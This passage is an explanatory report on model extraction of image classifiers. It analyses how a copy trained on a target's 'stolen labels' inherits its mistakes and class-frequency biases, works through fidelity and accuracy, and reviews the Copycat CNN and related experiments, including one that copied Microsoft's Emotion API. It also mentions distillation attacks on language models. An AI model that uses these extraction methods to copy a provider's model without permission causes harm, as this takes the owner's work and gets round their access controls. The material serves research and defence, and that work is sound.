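# Stolen labels in model extraction: how a target model's answers differ from ground truth, and what that does to the copy

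## How a copy is trained on another model's answers

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is the practice of reproducing a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "rabbit". A developer builds a classifier by collecting pictures, having people label them, and adjusting the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Many companies keep the parameters and training pictures private and sell access to the model over the internet. Each answer the model gives can serve as a label for the picture sent to it, so a customer who collects enough answers can train another classifier on them.

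Papers on model extraction use different names for the copy. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. They call the model under attack the target model and the model trained on its answers the substitute. Other papers call the latter a surrogate, clone, thief, knockoff or copycat, and this report uses "copy" for all of them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes model extraction as an attempt to learn a model's architecture and parameters. A copy trained on answers reproduces its target's behaviour, so it need not have the same architecture or parameters.

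The same technique has legitimate uses. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" network on the outputs of a large "teacher", usually with full access to both. For language models, "distillation" now also refers to the hostile version. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines it as training a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs, and the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies' large-scale use of it on American models.

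### From unlabelled pictures to a trained copy

The copier first collects pictures, which need no labels, to form the query set. The copier then sends each picture to the target and stores the answer as that picture's label. Finally, the copier trains the copy on the labelled pictures in the ordinary way, with the target's answers in place of human annotations.

*Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018), an early demonstration on deep image classifiers, introduced the term "stolen labels" for the target's answers. An original label is the ground-truth annotation that came with a dataset. Suppose a public dataset contains a photograph of a dog, annotated "dog", and the target classifies it as a cat. The stolen label is "cat", and the copy trains on it. Correia-Silva and colleagues discarded any original labels at the outset as irrelevant, and nothing in the training procedure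 marks the stolen label as wrong.

"Label leakage" has two unrelated meanings. In model extraction, it means that labels reach an outsider through a model's answers. In data preparation, it is a fault in which the predictors contain the outcome itself, a stand-in for it, or information from after the event (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026). *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that predicted deaths in hospital and scored very well using diagnosis codes such as "brain death", which the hospital finalises only after the patient has left or died.

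The copier also has to choose a network to train. Correia-Silva and colleagues started with one already trained on other images, replaced its final layer with one that had an output for each of the target's classes, and continued training on the stolen labels. The score of a copy made this way depends partly on the earlier training, not only on the stolen labels. Of the 47 image-classifier papers in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, only 18 state how the copy's training began. Nine of these started from scratch, seven started from a pre-trained network, and two tried both.

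Query sets differ in how closely they resemble the target's own material. The review sorts them into four kinds:

- original data, drawn from the same distribution as the target's training set
- problem-domain data, which has the same subject matter but a different distribution
- non-problem-domain data, which fits neither the subject nor the distribution
- data-free attacks, which train the copy on artificial images only

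"In-domain" images belong to the target's task and include both of the first two kinds, while "out-of-domain" images are unrelated to it. For a classifier of facial expressions, a new set of faces is in-domain and a set of landscapes is out-of-domain. Oliynyk and colleagues found query sets described as out-of-domain that shared some categories or even samples with the target's data. Some researchers removed the overlap, while others only reported it.

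The number of queries varies just as widely. Most experiments in the review used fewer than 50,000, whereas data-free attacks commonly needed millions.

### Hard labels and soft labels

A target model can give its answers in more or less detail. A hard label is only the top class, such as "cat". A soft label is a probability for every class, say 55% cat, 40% dog and 5% rabbit. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also lists levels of detail in between, such as the top class with its score, or the scores of the few most likely classes.

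The difference enters training through the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If *p* is the label written as a list of probabilities and *q* is the copy's own output, the loss on one picture is

−(*p*_cat · log *q*_cat + *p*_dog · log *q*_dog + *p*_rabbit · log *q*_rabbit).

With the hard label "cat", *p* is (1, 0, 0) and the loss reduces to −log *q*_cat. This falls as the copy becomes more certain of "cat" and reaches zero at complete certainty. With the soft label, *p* is (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), and the loss is smallest when the copy gives exactly those probabilities. The copy can therefore learn from the soft label, but not from the hard one, that the target was nearly undecided between cat and dog. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025), an experimental study of what makes extraction succeed, reports that every earlier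 paper it reviewed that compared the two kinds of output found better copies with probabilities. Many attacks still use hard labels because a service may return nothing else.

### Four scores on one test set

Whether a copy is good depends on what it is compared with. For example, a test set might contain 100 pictures that neither the target nor any copy has trained on, with original labels of 60 cats, 30 dogs and 10 rabbits.

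The target labels 54 of the 60 cats, 18 of the 30 dogs and 6 of the 10 rabbits correctly. It labels the other 6 cats as dogs, and the other 12 dogs and 4 rabbits as cats. Its accuracy, the share of items on which its answer matches the original label, is 78%. Its accuracy by class is 90% for cats, 60% for dogs and 60% for rabbits, and the mean of these three figures, called macro-averaged accuracy, is 70%. It is lower because cats, the target's best class, make up three-fifths of the test set but count for only a third of the macro average.

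The other two scores compare a copy with its target. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share of items on which the copy gives the target's answer, right or wrong. Joint accuracy, which Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber introduced, is the share of items that both models get right. Fidelity minus joint accuracy is the share of items on which the copy repeats the target's wrong answer.

Three imaginary copies of this target make different errors. Copy A gives the same answers as the target except on six pictures that the target labels correctly, where it mistakes three cats for dogs and three dogs for cats. Copy B is right on nine pictures in ten in every class, and its errors confuse the same animals as the target's. Copy C makes exactly as many errors of each type as the target, but always on different pictures.

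| | Target | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy and target right | – | 72 | 71 | 56 |
| Copy right, target wrong | – | 0 | 19 | 22 |
| Copy repeats the target's mistake | – | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Copy wrong, target right | – | 6 | 7 | 22 |
| **Accuracy** | 78% | 72% | 90% | 78% |
| **Macro-averaged accuracy** | 70% | 65% | 90% | 70% |
| **Joint accuracy** | – | 72% | 71% | 56% |
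| **Fidelity** | – | 94% | 74% | 56% |
| Answers: cat / dog / rabbit | 70 / 24 / 6 | 70 / 24 / 6 | 58 / 33 / 9 | 70 / 24 / 6 |

Copy A agrees with the target on 94 pictures but gets 28 wrong, so it is faithful without being accurate. Copy B is 12 points more accurate than the target but disagrees with it on about a quarter of the pictures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit model explanations, notes that high accuracy and low agreement can occur together.

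A copy can match its target's accuracy without giving the same answers, though identical answers do guarantee identical accuracy. Correia-Silva and colleagues scored their copies by dividing the copy's macro-averaged accuracy by the target's, and wrote that a perfect copy, with identical macro-averaged accuracy, would get the same images right and wrong as the target. Copy C scores 100% on their ratio but contradicts the target on 44 pictures.

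Jagielski and colleagues, who organised the field around accuracy and fidelity, pointed out that the two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce errors that an accurate one should avoid. Two models can differ in accuracy only through the items on which they disagree, so a fidelity of 94% keeps a copy's accuracy within six percentage points of its target's. At 100% fidelity, the copy would have the target's accuracy of 78%. The 2025 review therefore advises reporting both fidelity and accuracy, and always giving the target's accuracy alongside the copy's.

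Fidelity has a weakness of its own, which is that competent models agree anyway. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of a test set must agree on at least 80% of it, even if neither has ever had contact with the other. High fidelity is therefore poor evidence that a copy has picked up its target's errors. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber deal with this by splitting the agreement in two:

- agreement where the target is right = joint accuracy ÷ target accuracy
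- agreement where the target is wrong = (fidelity − joint accuracy) ÷ (100% − target accuracy)

Copy A scores 92% on the first measure and 100% on the second, while Copy B scores 91% and 14%. Almost all of the difference between the copies comes from the 22 pictures that the target gets wrong.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison. When Jagielski and colleagues extracted a classifier of clothing images, fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images and 60.2% on random ones. Even on ordinary inputs, copies with high average fidelity can disagree on many individual cases. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extracted models that predict facts about people from census data, then generated thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. When the task was predicting income, some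 variants that still had high fidelity contradicted the original copy on 8% to 10% of the people. This result doesn't measure how much independently extracted copies would differ, because the variants were made by altering one finished copy.

### Three class distributions

Class frequencies, the shares of a set that fall in each class, cause confusion because an extraction experiment contains several sets of answers.

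The copy trains on the stolen labels for the query set. Suppose the copier sends the cat, dog and rabbit classifier 1,000 out-of-domain pictures of furniture, food and streets. The target must assign each picture to one of its three classes, and it might label 700 "dog", 250 "cat" and 50 "rabbit". These frequencies depend on both the pictures and how the target divides up its input space, so a different query set would give different ones.

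On the test set in the invented example, the same target model answers "cat" 70 times, "dog" 24 times and "rabbit" 6 times, while the true frequencies are 60, 30 and 10. The model overuses "cat" on its own task, but someone who judged it by the query set, where "dog" is the most common stolen label, would conclude that it overuses "dog".

The remaining distribution is that of the copy's answers on the test set. They may lean towards "dog", like the labels the copy trained on, towards "cat", like the target's answers on real animals, or towards neither. A copy can match the target's frequencies and still answer many individual inputs differently. Copy C has the same 70, 24 and 6 as the target, but its fidelity is 56%.

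Remedies for class imbalance can change either the training data or the scoring. In one of their two attacks, Baltz and colleagues balanced the pool of query data by the classes that the target predicted. This changes the stolen labels the copy is trained on but not the target itself. Macro-averaging changes only the scoring. It keeps a common class in the test set from outweighing a rare one, but it doesn't correct a training set in which one class is scarce.

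The dispute over how useful stolen labels are involves three questions. The first is whether the copy learns the target's mistakes. The share of those mistakes that the copy repeats is direct evidence of this, while overall fidelity is only weak evidence. The second is whether uneven class frequencies in the stolen labels harm the copy. Testing this requires a comparison that changes the frequencies and as little else as possible, with a score for each class. The third is how much both effects vary from one task to another, since a target with two classes and one with a thousand may divide the same query set very differently.

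## How stolen labels depart from the original labels

The target's answer for an in-domain picture is either right or wrong, because the picture has a correct class. A picture of a sofa sent to a classifier of cats, dogs and rabbits has no correct class, so labels like this have no error rate and need to be analyzed separately.

### In-domain queries

Let *p*_i now stand for the share of the query set whose original label is *i*, and *C*_ij for the chance that the target labels an item of class *i* as *j*. The *C*_ij values form the target's confusion matrix. Its diagonal holds each class's recall, the share of that class's items that the target labels correctly.

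Items with the stolen label *j* can come from any class. Class *i* contributes a share *p*_i · *C*_ij of the whole query set, and adding up these contributions gives the stolen share of *j*:

*q*_j = Σ_i *p*_i · *C*_ij

*Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023), a textbook on estimating class frequencies, derives the same equation from the law of total probability. The equation is exact if the confusion matrix *C* is measured on the query set itself, but gives only a prediction if *C* is measured on other pictures.

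Take a query set of 900 A's and 100 B's, and two targets that differ only in their recall on A:

| | Recall 98% on A, 70% on B | Recall 90% on A, 70% on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's labelled A | 882 | 810 |
| A's labelled B | 18 | 90 |
| B's labelled B | 70 | 70 |
| B's labelled A | 30 | 30 |
| **Stolen B labels** | 88 | 160 |
| **Wrong among the B labels** | 18 (20%) | 90 (56%) |
| **Wrong among all labels** | 48 (4.8%) | 120 (12%) |

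A target with 98% recall on A mislabels few A's, but a fifth of its B labels are wrong because there are nine A's for every B. With 90% recall on A, the items it labels B include more A's than B's. Recall on B is the same in both columns, so a copier who knew only that figure could not tell how reliable a B label is.

The two targets also shift the class frequencies in opposite directions. B makes up 10% of the true labels. Its share falls to 8.8% in the first column, where the target mislabels 30 B's and labels 18 A's as B. It rises to 16% in the second, where the target also mislabels 30 B's but labels 90 A's as B.

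Whether a target overuses or underuses a label depends on the query set as well as the target. If the target's recall is 98% on A and 70% on B, B's share of the stolen labels is 2% + 0.68 · *p*_B, where *p*_B is B's true share of the queries. B then gets 2.7% of the labels when it makes up 1% of the queries, and 36% when it makes up half. With the same two recalls, the target overuses B when its true share is below 6.25% and underuses it when the share is above that.

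### The bias of "classify and count"

Researchers in quantification have studied this problem for longer than those in model extraction. They try to estimate how common each class is in a collection, such as the share of news articles about terrorism. The obvious method, "classify and count", is to run a classifier over the collection and count its answers. The result is *q*_j, the same quantity as the stolen class frequencies.

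In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005), a text classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives scored nearly 90% on a standard measure of accuracy, but it consistently misjudged the share of positives when the test collection departed from an even split. Across 21 tasks, more training data did not make the counts more accurate. When 20% of the test items were positive, classifiers trained on about 30% positives counted most accurately, so matching the training mix to the test mix wouldn't have removed the bias either.

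The bias arises because false positives and false negatives rarely cancel. *Learning to Quantify* compares a classifier that makes 10 errors of each kind with one that makes 8 false positives and 10 false negatives. The second classifier makes fewer errors but gives a worse count, because it counts 2 too few positives while the first counts the right number. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) makes the same point algebraically and concludes that classify and count is "rarely unbiased".

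Classifiers trained on imbalanced data tend to predict the most common class too often. Esuli and colleagues cite an experiment on 5,148 test sets in which a standard text classifier averaged 0.109 false negatives per false positive for the majority class. A target model with this bias would make the stolen labels of an in-domain query set more imbalanced than the original labels. The 90% column above shows that the opposite can also happen.

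*Re-assessing the "Classify and Count" quantification method* (Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) argued that the method looked worse than it is because earlier comparisons had used badly tuned versions. On three sets of positive and negative reviews, tuning the classifier specifically for counting brought the method close to the best ones, though still behind some of them. This helps a copier little, because the copier takes the target as its owner tuned it, and the owner probably wanted correct individual answers.

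If someone knows the confusion matrix, the equation can be run backwards. With two classes,

*p*_B = (*q*_B − *C*_AB) / (*C*_BB − *C*_AB).

For the first target, this gives (8.8% − 2%) / (70% − 2%) = 10%, the true share. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the version for many classes and warns that the result may not be a valid set of shares. If the same target labelled only 1% of another sample as B, for example, the formula would return about −1.5%.

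The correction also assumes that the confusion matrix stays the same from one collection to the next, an assumption Esuli and colleagues call questionable. A target with 70% recall on its owner's sharp photographs may do much worse on a copier's blurred ones. Even a perfect correction recovers only each class's share, so the 88 B labels would still include 18 A's that the copier couldn't identify.

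### How far the frequencies can move

The target's error rate limits the shift in class frequencies. A convenient measure of the shift is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

½ Σ_j |*p*_j − *q*_j| ≤ share of queries that the target labels wrongly.

The distance also equals the largest gap between the stolen and original labels in the share of any group of classes. An item can count towards a group under its stolen label but not under its original label only if the two labels differ, so no group's share can grow by more than the share of mislabelled items. This includes the group with the largest gap, so the distance cannot exceed the share of mislabelled items.

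In the two examples, the distances are 1.2 and 6 percentage points, while the error rates are 4.8% and 12%. The distance reaches the limit only when no errors cancel out, for instance when some B's are labeled A but no A's are labeled B.

A copier can use the bound to detect errors. If a query set contains equal numbers of A's and B's and 65% of the answers are A, at least 15% of the stolen labels must be wrong. Matching frequencies, however, don't show that the labels are correct. If the target labels 30 of 900 A's as B and 30 of 100 B's as A, 30% of the stolen B labels are wrong even though the totals are still 900 and 100. In the extreme case, the target labels all 100 B's as A and 100 of the A's as B, so the totals still match but every B label is wrong.

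The bound also gives little protection to rare classes, because it limits the absolute shift in a class's share of the labels. An error rate of 1% allows a shift of only one percentage point, but that is enough to remove every label of a class that makes up 1% of the query set.

### Out-of-domain queries

The target must assign every input to one of its classes, so it divides the whole input space into regions, one per class. For pictures with no correct class, *q*_j is the share of the query set that falls in the target's region for *j*. There is no *p* to start from and no error rate to limit the result, so all the queries could land in a single region.

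Correia-Silva and colleagues found a similar case in 2018, when they sent more than 3.42 million general pictures to Microsoft's Emotion API, a commercial service that recognised facial expressions. They submitted each whole picture as if it were a face. The service answered "contempt" for fewer than 60 of them, under 0.002%, and the researchers dropped that class from the copy. The count is almost no evidence of how well the service recognised contempt on real faces.

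In a 2021 follow-up, Correia-Silva and colleagues queried seven classifiers, for tasks ranging from handwritten digits to traffic signs, with about 3.1 million photographs and obtained labels in every class. When they used 3 million images of random pixels instead, the labels were so unevenly distributed that they could not get examples of all the classes. The classifiers were the same both times, so the difference came from where the two kinds of image fell in the input space.

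Many real query sets mix inputs that belong to the target's classes with inputs that don't. If a tenth of the pictures sent to a pet classifier show pets, the confusion-matrix equation gives the label frequencies for that tenth, and the shape of the target's decision regions determines them for the rest. The overall frequencies are the weighted average of the two, and the copier cannot separate them because it sees only the combined result.

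### Why the target's mistakes are not random noise

A model trained on wrong labels may or may not repeat the errors, depending on whether they follow a pattern it can learn.

Suppose that the B's in the first example are rabbits and the A's are cats, and that an annotator labels 30% of the rabbits as cats at random. Then 70% of the labels are "rabbit" both for rabbits seen from the front and for rabbits seen from behind. A model trained with cross-entropy on enough of these pictures will give "rabbit" a probability of about 70% for either view. Its top answer is then correct, even though 30% of its training labels for rabbits were wrong. More data makes this result more reliable, because the errors average out.

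Now suppose that the target mislabels 30% of rabbits because it labels every rabbit seen from behind as a cat. Since all the training labels for that view are "cat", the copy minimizes its loss by giving "cat" a probability of 1, and more data only reinforces the error. The annotator and the target have the same confusion matrix and class frequencies, so counting labels cannot distinguish the two cases.

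The target's errors follow this pattern because its answer is a fixed function of the input. In the 2021 Copycat paper, the hard label is the class to which the target gives the highest probability, so sending the same picture again returns the same label. A service could add randomness to its outputs as a defence, but averaging repeated answers would recover the target's usual answer, which may still be wrong.

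The target network fits the stolen labels perfectly because it produced them. A network can fit randomly corrupted labels perfectly only by memorising which pictures have wrong labels, which doesn't help it label new pictures. The errors in stolen labels come from a rule that also predicts how the target will label new pictures. A copier who tests the copy on held-out stolen labels won't notice that it has learned the target's mistakes, because matching those mistakes counts as correct.

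### What would happen with unlimited data

Changing the query set changes which inputs the copy trains on, but not the label each input receives. Training on original labels is different because class frequencies can alter the best answer for an input.

Changing the mix of classes in a set of pictures can change the best guess under the original labels without changing it under the stolen ones. Suppose some pictures are so blurred that they could belong to either class, and that they make up 2% of A's and 20% of B's. In a set of 900 A's and 100 B's, 18 of the blurred pictures have the original label A and 20 have B, so the best guess for them is B. In a set of 950 A's and 50 B's, 19 have A and 10 have B, so the best guess is A. But if the blurred pictures are indistinguishable, the target gives them all the same label, say A, and the answer for a copy to learn is A in both sets.

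The same reasoning extends to the whole input space. Write *f*(*x*) for the target's answer to an input *x*, *g*(*x*) for the copy's answer, and *w*(*x*) for how often *x* appears among the queries. The copy's rate of disagreement with the stolen labels is

Σ_x *w*(*x*) · [*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)],

where the bracket is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. The sum is zero when *g* equals *f* on every input that appears. Making some inputs more common changes their weights, but a sum of zeros remains zero whatever the weights are. Duplicating the pictures of a scarce class, one of the usual remedies for skew, wouldn't move this minimum either.

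So the copy would match the target everywhere on the test set, including every mistake, if the queries were unlimited and covered the kinds of input in the test set, the copy were flexible enough to represent the target's function, and training found the best fit. The class frequencies of the stolen labels would then have no effect. The 98% target above is right on 952 of its 1,000 pictures, and a perfect copy would be right on the same 952.

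The coverage condition is hard to meet. Three million draws of random pixels did not produce an example of every class. Random draws would eventually produce every possible image, but even a 32-by-32-pixel grey image with 256 levels of brightness has more than 10^2,400 possible versions.

For photographs, Correia-Silva and colleagues offered visual evidence of coverage. They plotted the target's internal representations of its own training images together with those of unrelated pictures with the same labels, and the two groups overlapped fairly well. The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the unrelated pictures that were nearest neighbours of the training images. They also rescaled each group by its own mean and spread, which removes any overall offset between the groups.

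### Where real copies fall short of the limit

With finite data, class frequencies matter because they determine how many examples the copy has of each region. Fewer than 60 pictures labelled "contempt" are too few to locate that class's boundary in detail. The copy has to fill the gaps between queries, and many ways of filling them fit the stolen labels equally well. Baltz and colleagues therefore describe extraction as an identification problem. When they altered the copied income classifier, even the mildest alterations left between 20% and 74% of people with a conflicting answer from at least one variant. That is a worst case over thousands of models, so it overstates the disagreement between any two of them.

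A copy can also fall short because its network has less capacity than the target's. In 2021 Correia-Silva and colleagues copied a VGG-16 classifier of 101 human actions into another VGG-16 and into AlexNet, an older and less capable network. Both copies trained on the same unrelated photographs with the same stolen labels. The VGG-16 copy reached 96.7% of the target's macro-averaged accuracy and the AlexNet copy 78.0%. Most of the AlexNet copy's shortfall comes from the network itself. The target scored 69.2% and the AlexNet copy about 54%, but an AlexNet trained on the target's own data with the original labels still scored only 58.0%.

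A copy with too little capacity has to be wrong somewhere, so the argument that frequencies don't matter fails even with unlimited data. The sum above can no longer reach zero, and its weights determine where the remaining errors fall. If the copy can reproduce either a region with 9% of the queries or one with 1%, but not both, it minimizes the sum by getting the 1% region wrong. The copy is therefore most likely to get a class wrong if that class is scarce among the stolen labels.

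Lastly, training adds its own biases, because neural networks tend to learn smooth boundaries rather than intricate ones, and a pre-trained copy starts with features learned from other pictures. Whether the copy learns the target's mistakes depends on how they are arranged. If the target mislabels a broad and recognisable group, such as all rabbits seen from behind, the copy will learn to do the same from a modest number of queries. If the mistakes are scattered in small pockets among correctly labelled pictures, a copy trained on few queries may smooth them over as it would random noise, and so give the right answer where the target was wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues did find that copies learn a target's correct answers better than its incorrect ones.

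Stolen labels also depend on chance, because the target's starting parameters and the order of its training pictures are random. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which fidelity stayed below 100% even though the copier had all of the target's training data and settings. The paper attributes the gap to randomness in training both models.

### What soft labels change

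Soft labels give different class frequencies from hard labels. If the target gives each of ten pictures the probabilities 55% cat, 40% dog and 5% rabbit, all ten hard labels are "cat", but the probabilities add up to 5.5 cats, 4 dogs and 0.5 rabbits. The confusion-matrix equation still holds if *C*_ij becomes the average probability that the target gives to class *j* on items of class *i*. The bound also holds if the average probability that the target gives to wrong classes replaces the error rate.

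The target's summed probabilities match the true class frequencies if it is calibrated on the query set, so that, for example, 70% of the pictures it rates 70% likely to be dogs are dogs. Forman dismissed this way of counting because calibration depends on the class mix, so probabilities that are right for one collection become wrong for another with a different mix. Esuli and colleagues accept this criticism. Calibration doesn't apply to a picture of a sofa if the target has no class for sofas, and the soft label then shows only how the target divides its probability among irrelevant classes.

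The second change is that the copy learns more from each query, because a soft label also shows how close the target was to giving another answer. This can help with scarce classes. A picture labelled 55% cat and 5% rabbit carries some information about the rabbit class, even if no picture in the query set has it as the top class.

Soft labels can give the copy much higher fidelity than hard labels. *CaBaGe* (2024), a data-free attack, reached 97.3% fidelity with soft labels and 91.0% with hard ones on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 89.6% with soft labels and 70.5% with hard ones.

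Soft labels contain the target's mistakes, just as hard labels do, and both are fixed functions of the input. If the target gives a photo of a dog 55% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", a perfect copy will give the same probabilities, so its top answer will also be "cat". The 40% reflects the target's uncertainty, but raising it to correct the mistake would increase the copy's training loss.

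## The view that the target's answers, mistakes included, are the right labels

If a target model labels a picture of a dog as a cat, "cat" is the right label for someone who wants a perfect copy of the model. Training on the annotator's label, "dog", would make the copy behave differently from the target. For this purpose, the original labels are noisy, because they differ from the target's answers wherever the target is wrong.

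Correia-Silva and colleagues based their 2018 attack on this idea. They started from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no change but a network gives a different answer. These images suggest that a network's classes extend well beyond the region its training pictures occupy, and that the network will make mistakes there. They inferred that a copier needs a large and varied query set to capture the target's behaviour. For pictures unrelated to the task, the target's answers are the only labels available. After their experiments, the researchers concluded that a copier may gain more from the target's answers, mistakes included, than from a smaller set of correctly labelled pictures.

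### The same pictures with two sets of labels

The experiments covered three tasks: recognising seven facial expressions, recognising nine kinds of object, and deciding whether a satellite picture shows a crosswalk. For each task, the researchers trained a target and assembled a separate set of in-domain pictures. They trained one network on these pictures with the original labels and another with the target's labels.

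Two more copies used general photographs from ImageNet and COCO, two large public collections. One trained only on about 3.4 million of these photographs with stolen labels. The other started from that copy and continued training on the in-domain pictures, also with stolen labels. The researchers did not adjust the proportions of the stolen labels, because an early attempt to match the target's class frequencies had not helped.

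The targets and copies were all VGG-16 networks, and within each task they all started from the same kind of pre-trained model. Their macro-averaged accuracies were:

| | Faces | Objects | Crosswalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| In-domain pictures, original labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| In-domain pictures, stolen labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| General photographs, stolen labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
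| General, then in-domain, stolen labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

Every network trained on stolen labels beat the one trained on original labels. Only the two rows for in-domain pictures alone isolate the effect of the labels, because the copies in the last two rows also trained on far more pictures. For faces, the general photographs outnumbered the in-domain pictures by about 52 to 1.

Replacing the original labels with stolen ones raised accuracy by 0.9 points for faces, 7.9 for objects and 2.1 for crosswalks. This closed about 15%, 60% and 70% of the accuracy gap between the target and the network trained on original labels.

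The paper gives one accuracy for each network and no spread over repeated runs. This matters most for the face test set, which had 1,236 faces, so a gain of 0.9 points is about 11 of them. In 2021, Correia-Silva and colleagues trained the face target three times from different random starting points and copied each one using general photographs. The copies averaged 96.7% of their targets' accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The 2018 gain from stolen labels, also measured as a percentage of the target's accuracy, was 1.1 points, so it could easily be chance.

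Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 7.9-point gain on objects, which amounts to about 710 of the 9,000 test pictures. The 2021 study of seven tasks reported almost the same gain on objects.

### What could explain the gain

Copied mistakes cannot have raised these scores directly, because the researchers scored every network against the test set's original labels. A copy that repeats the target's mistake on a test picture is marked wrong. The stolen labels must therefore have helped the copy give more correct answers.

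The target got 4.7% of the test pictures wrong and the object copy trained on in-domain pictures got 10.0% wrong, so more than half of the copy's errors were on pictures that the target classified correctly. Mistakes in the training labels might still have helped the copy indirectly, by making the target's rule easier to learn, but the experiment cannot separate this from other effects.

The most plausible alternative is that the datasets follow different labelling conventions. The object target was trained on CIFAR-10, and the test pictures came from CIFAR-10, but the in-domain query pictures came from STL-10. One dataset might count a pickup as a car and the other as a truck. A network trained on STL-10's original labels would then lose points on the CIFAR-10 test. The target's labels for the STL-10 pictures would follow CIFAR-10's conventions, so some would differ from the original labels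 and still be correct by the test's standard.

The differences between the tasks fit this explanation. In the crosswalk task, the target's training pictures and the test pictures both came from Europe, while the query pictures came from America and Asia. In the face task, the target trained on five datasets, the query pictures came from a sixth and the test pictures from a seventh. The face target was therefore not trained directly on the test set's conventions, and the face task showed the smallest gain. This is only an inference from three tasks that differ in many other ways, and differences in how the pictures look from one dataset to another could produce the same pattern.

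The target's labels may also be more consistent than the annotations it was trained on. If annotators label some wide-eyed faces "fear" and very similar ones "surprise", a network trained on their labels has to fit both. The target applies one rule to all of these faces, so its labels may be easier to learn even if they are no more correct.

Another possibility comes from how the researchers enlarged their small datasets. They altered each picture in 22 ways, such as cropping, rotating and blurring, and made three versions of each alteration. Every altered picture kept its source's original label, but the target labelled each one separately. The in-domain face set had 65,660 pictures, which works out at 980 photographs with 67 versions each. The copy therefore learned from 67 answers per photograph, compared with one annotation for the network trained on original labels. If a crop removed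 the mouth from a smiling face, the original label would still be "happy", but the target would classify what was left.

The three explanations for why stolen labels help are that they suit the test better, that they are more consistent, and that they describe the altered pictures better. None of these requires the copy to benefit from the target's mistakes. The 2018 paper doesn't report how many labels changed when the target relabelled the in-domain pictures, or how often the copies repeated the target's wrong answers.

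Jagielski and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2019, but a difference in conventions is less likely to explain their results. Their target, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained networks of two sizes on ImageNet's training pictures, using either the dataset's labels or the target's probabilities, and tested them on ImageNet. They reported top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five most likely.

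| | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, stolen labels | Fidelity, original labels | Fidelity, stolen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, 10% of pictures | 81.9% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| Larger network, 10% of pictures | 83.5% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Smaller network, all pictures | 92.5% | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Larger network, all pictures | 93.7% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 96.2% |

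Stolen labels helped in every case, so they can help even when the datasets match. But these were soft labels, and the gain may have come from the extra detail in the probabilities. Accuracy and fidelity also rose together, which could happen because the copies learned more of the target's correct answers.

### Copying a poor target

Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied Microsoft's Emotion API, using the same query pictures and test set as in their face experiment. Labeling the in-domain faces cost $6.57, while labeling the general photographs cost $342.07 and took almost four days.

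The service scored only 35.1% on the test set, where guessing among seven expressions would give about 14%. The copy trained on in-domain faces scored 35.4%, the one trained on general photographs 34.1%, and the one trained on both 34.8%.

These results are stronger evidence than the three-task comparison that a copy takes on its target's weaknesses. On the same test set, a network trained on the in-domain faces with their original labels scored 82.5%, while one trained on those faces with the service's labels scored 35.4%. The pictures and the network design were the same, so the labels are the obvious explanation for the 47-point drop.

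The scores don't show that the copy and the service missed the same faces. Two very accurate models have to agree on most pictures, but two models with 35% accuracy may not agree on any. Suppose the service is right on 35 of 100 test faces. A copy could be right on 35 different faces and give a different wrong answer from the service on the remaining 30. Both would score 35% without agreeing on a single face. The real copies probably agreed with the service much more often than this, since they learned from its answers, but their accuracies don't show how often.

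In the 2021 follow-up, Correia-Silva and colleagues reached 90.3% of the service's accuracy with one million general photographs and 96.4% with three million, but they again did not report how often the copy agreed with the service.

They did compare heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to an answer, for their own targets and copies. The heatmaps looked similar. In the face task, for instance, both models relied on the areas around the mouth and eyes. They took this as support for their claim that the copies reproduce the target's classification function. However, an expression classifier trained without access to the target would probably use the mouth and eyes too. The comparison covered pictures that both models or only one of them got right, but not pictures that both got wrong, which would be the most relevant to copied mistakes.

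The Emotion API test also shows how much accuracy a copier can lose by treating the target's answers as correct. The network trained on original labels was more than twice as accurate as the service, so it would score 235% on the researchers' ratio of copy accuracy to target accuracy, where 100% is meant to be perfect. This network is a better choice for recognising expressions than any of the copies, which are better only for reproducing the service's behaviour.

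### When a copier needs the target's mistakes

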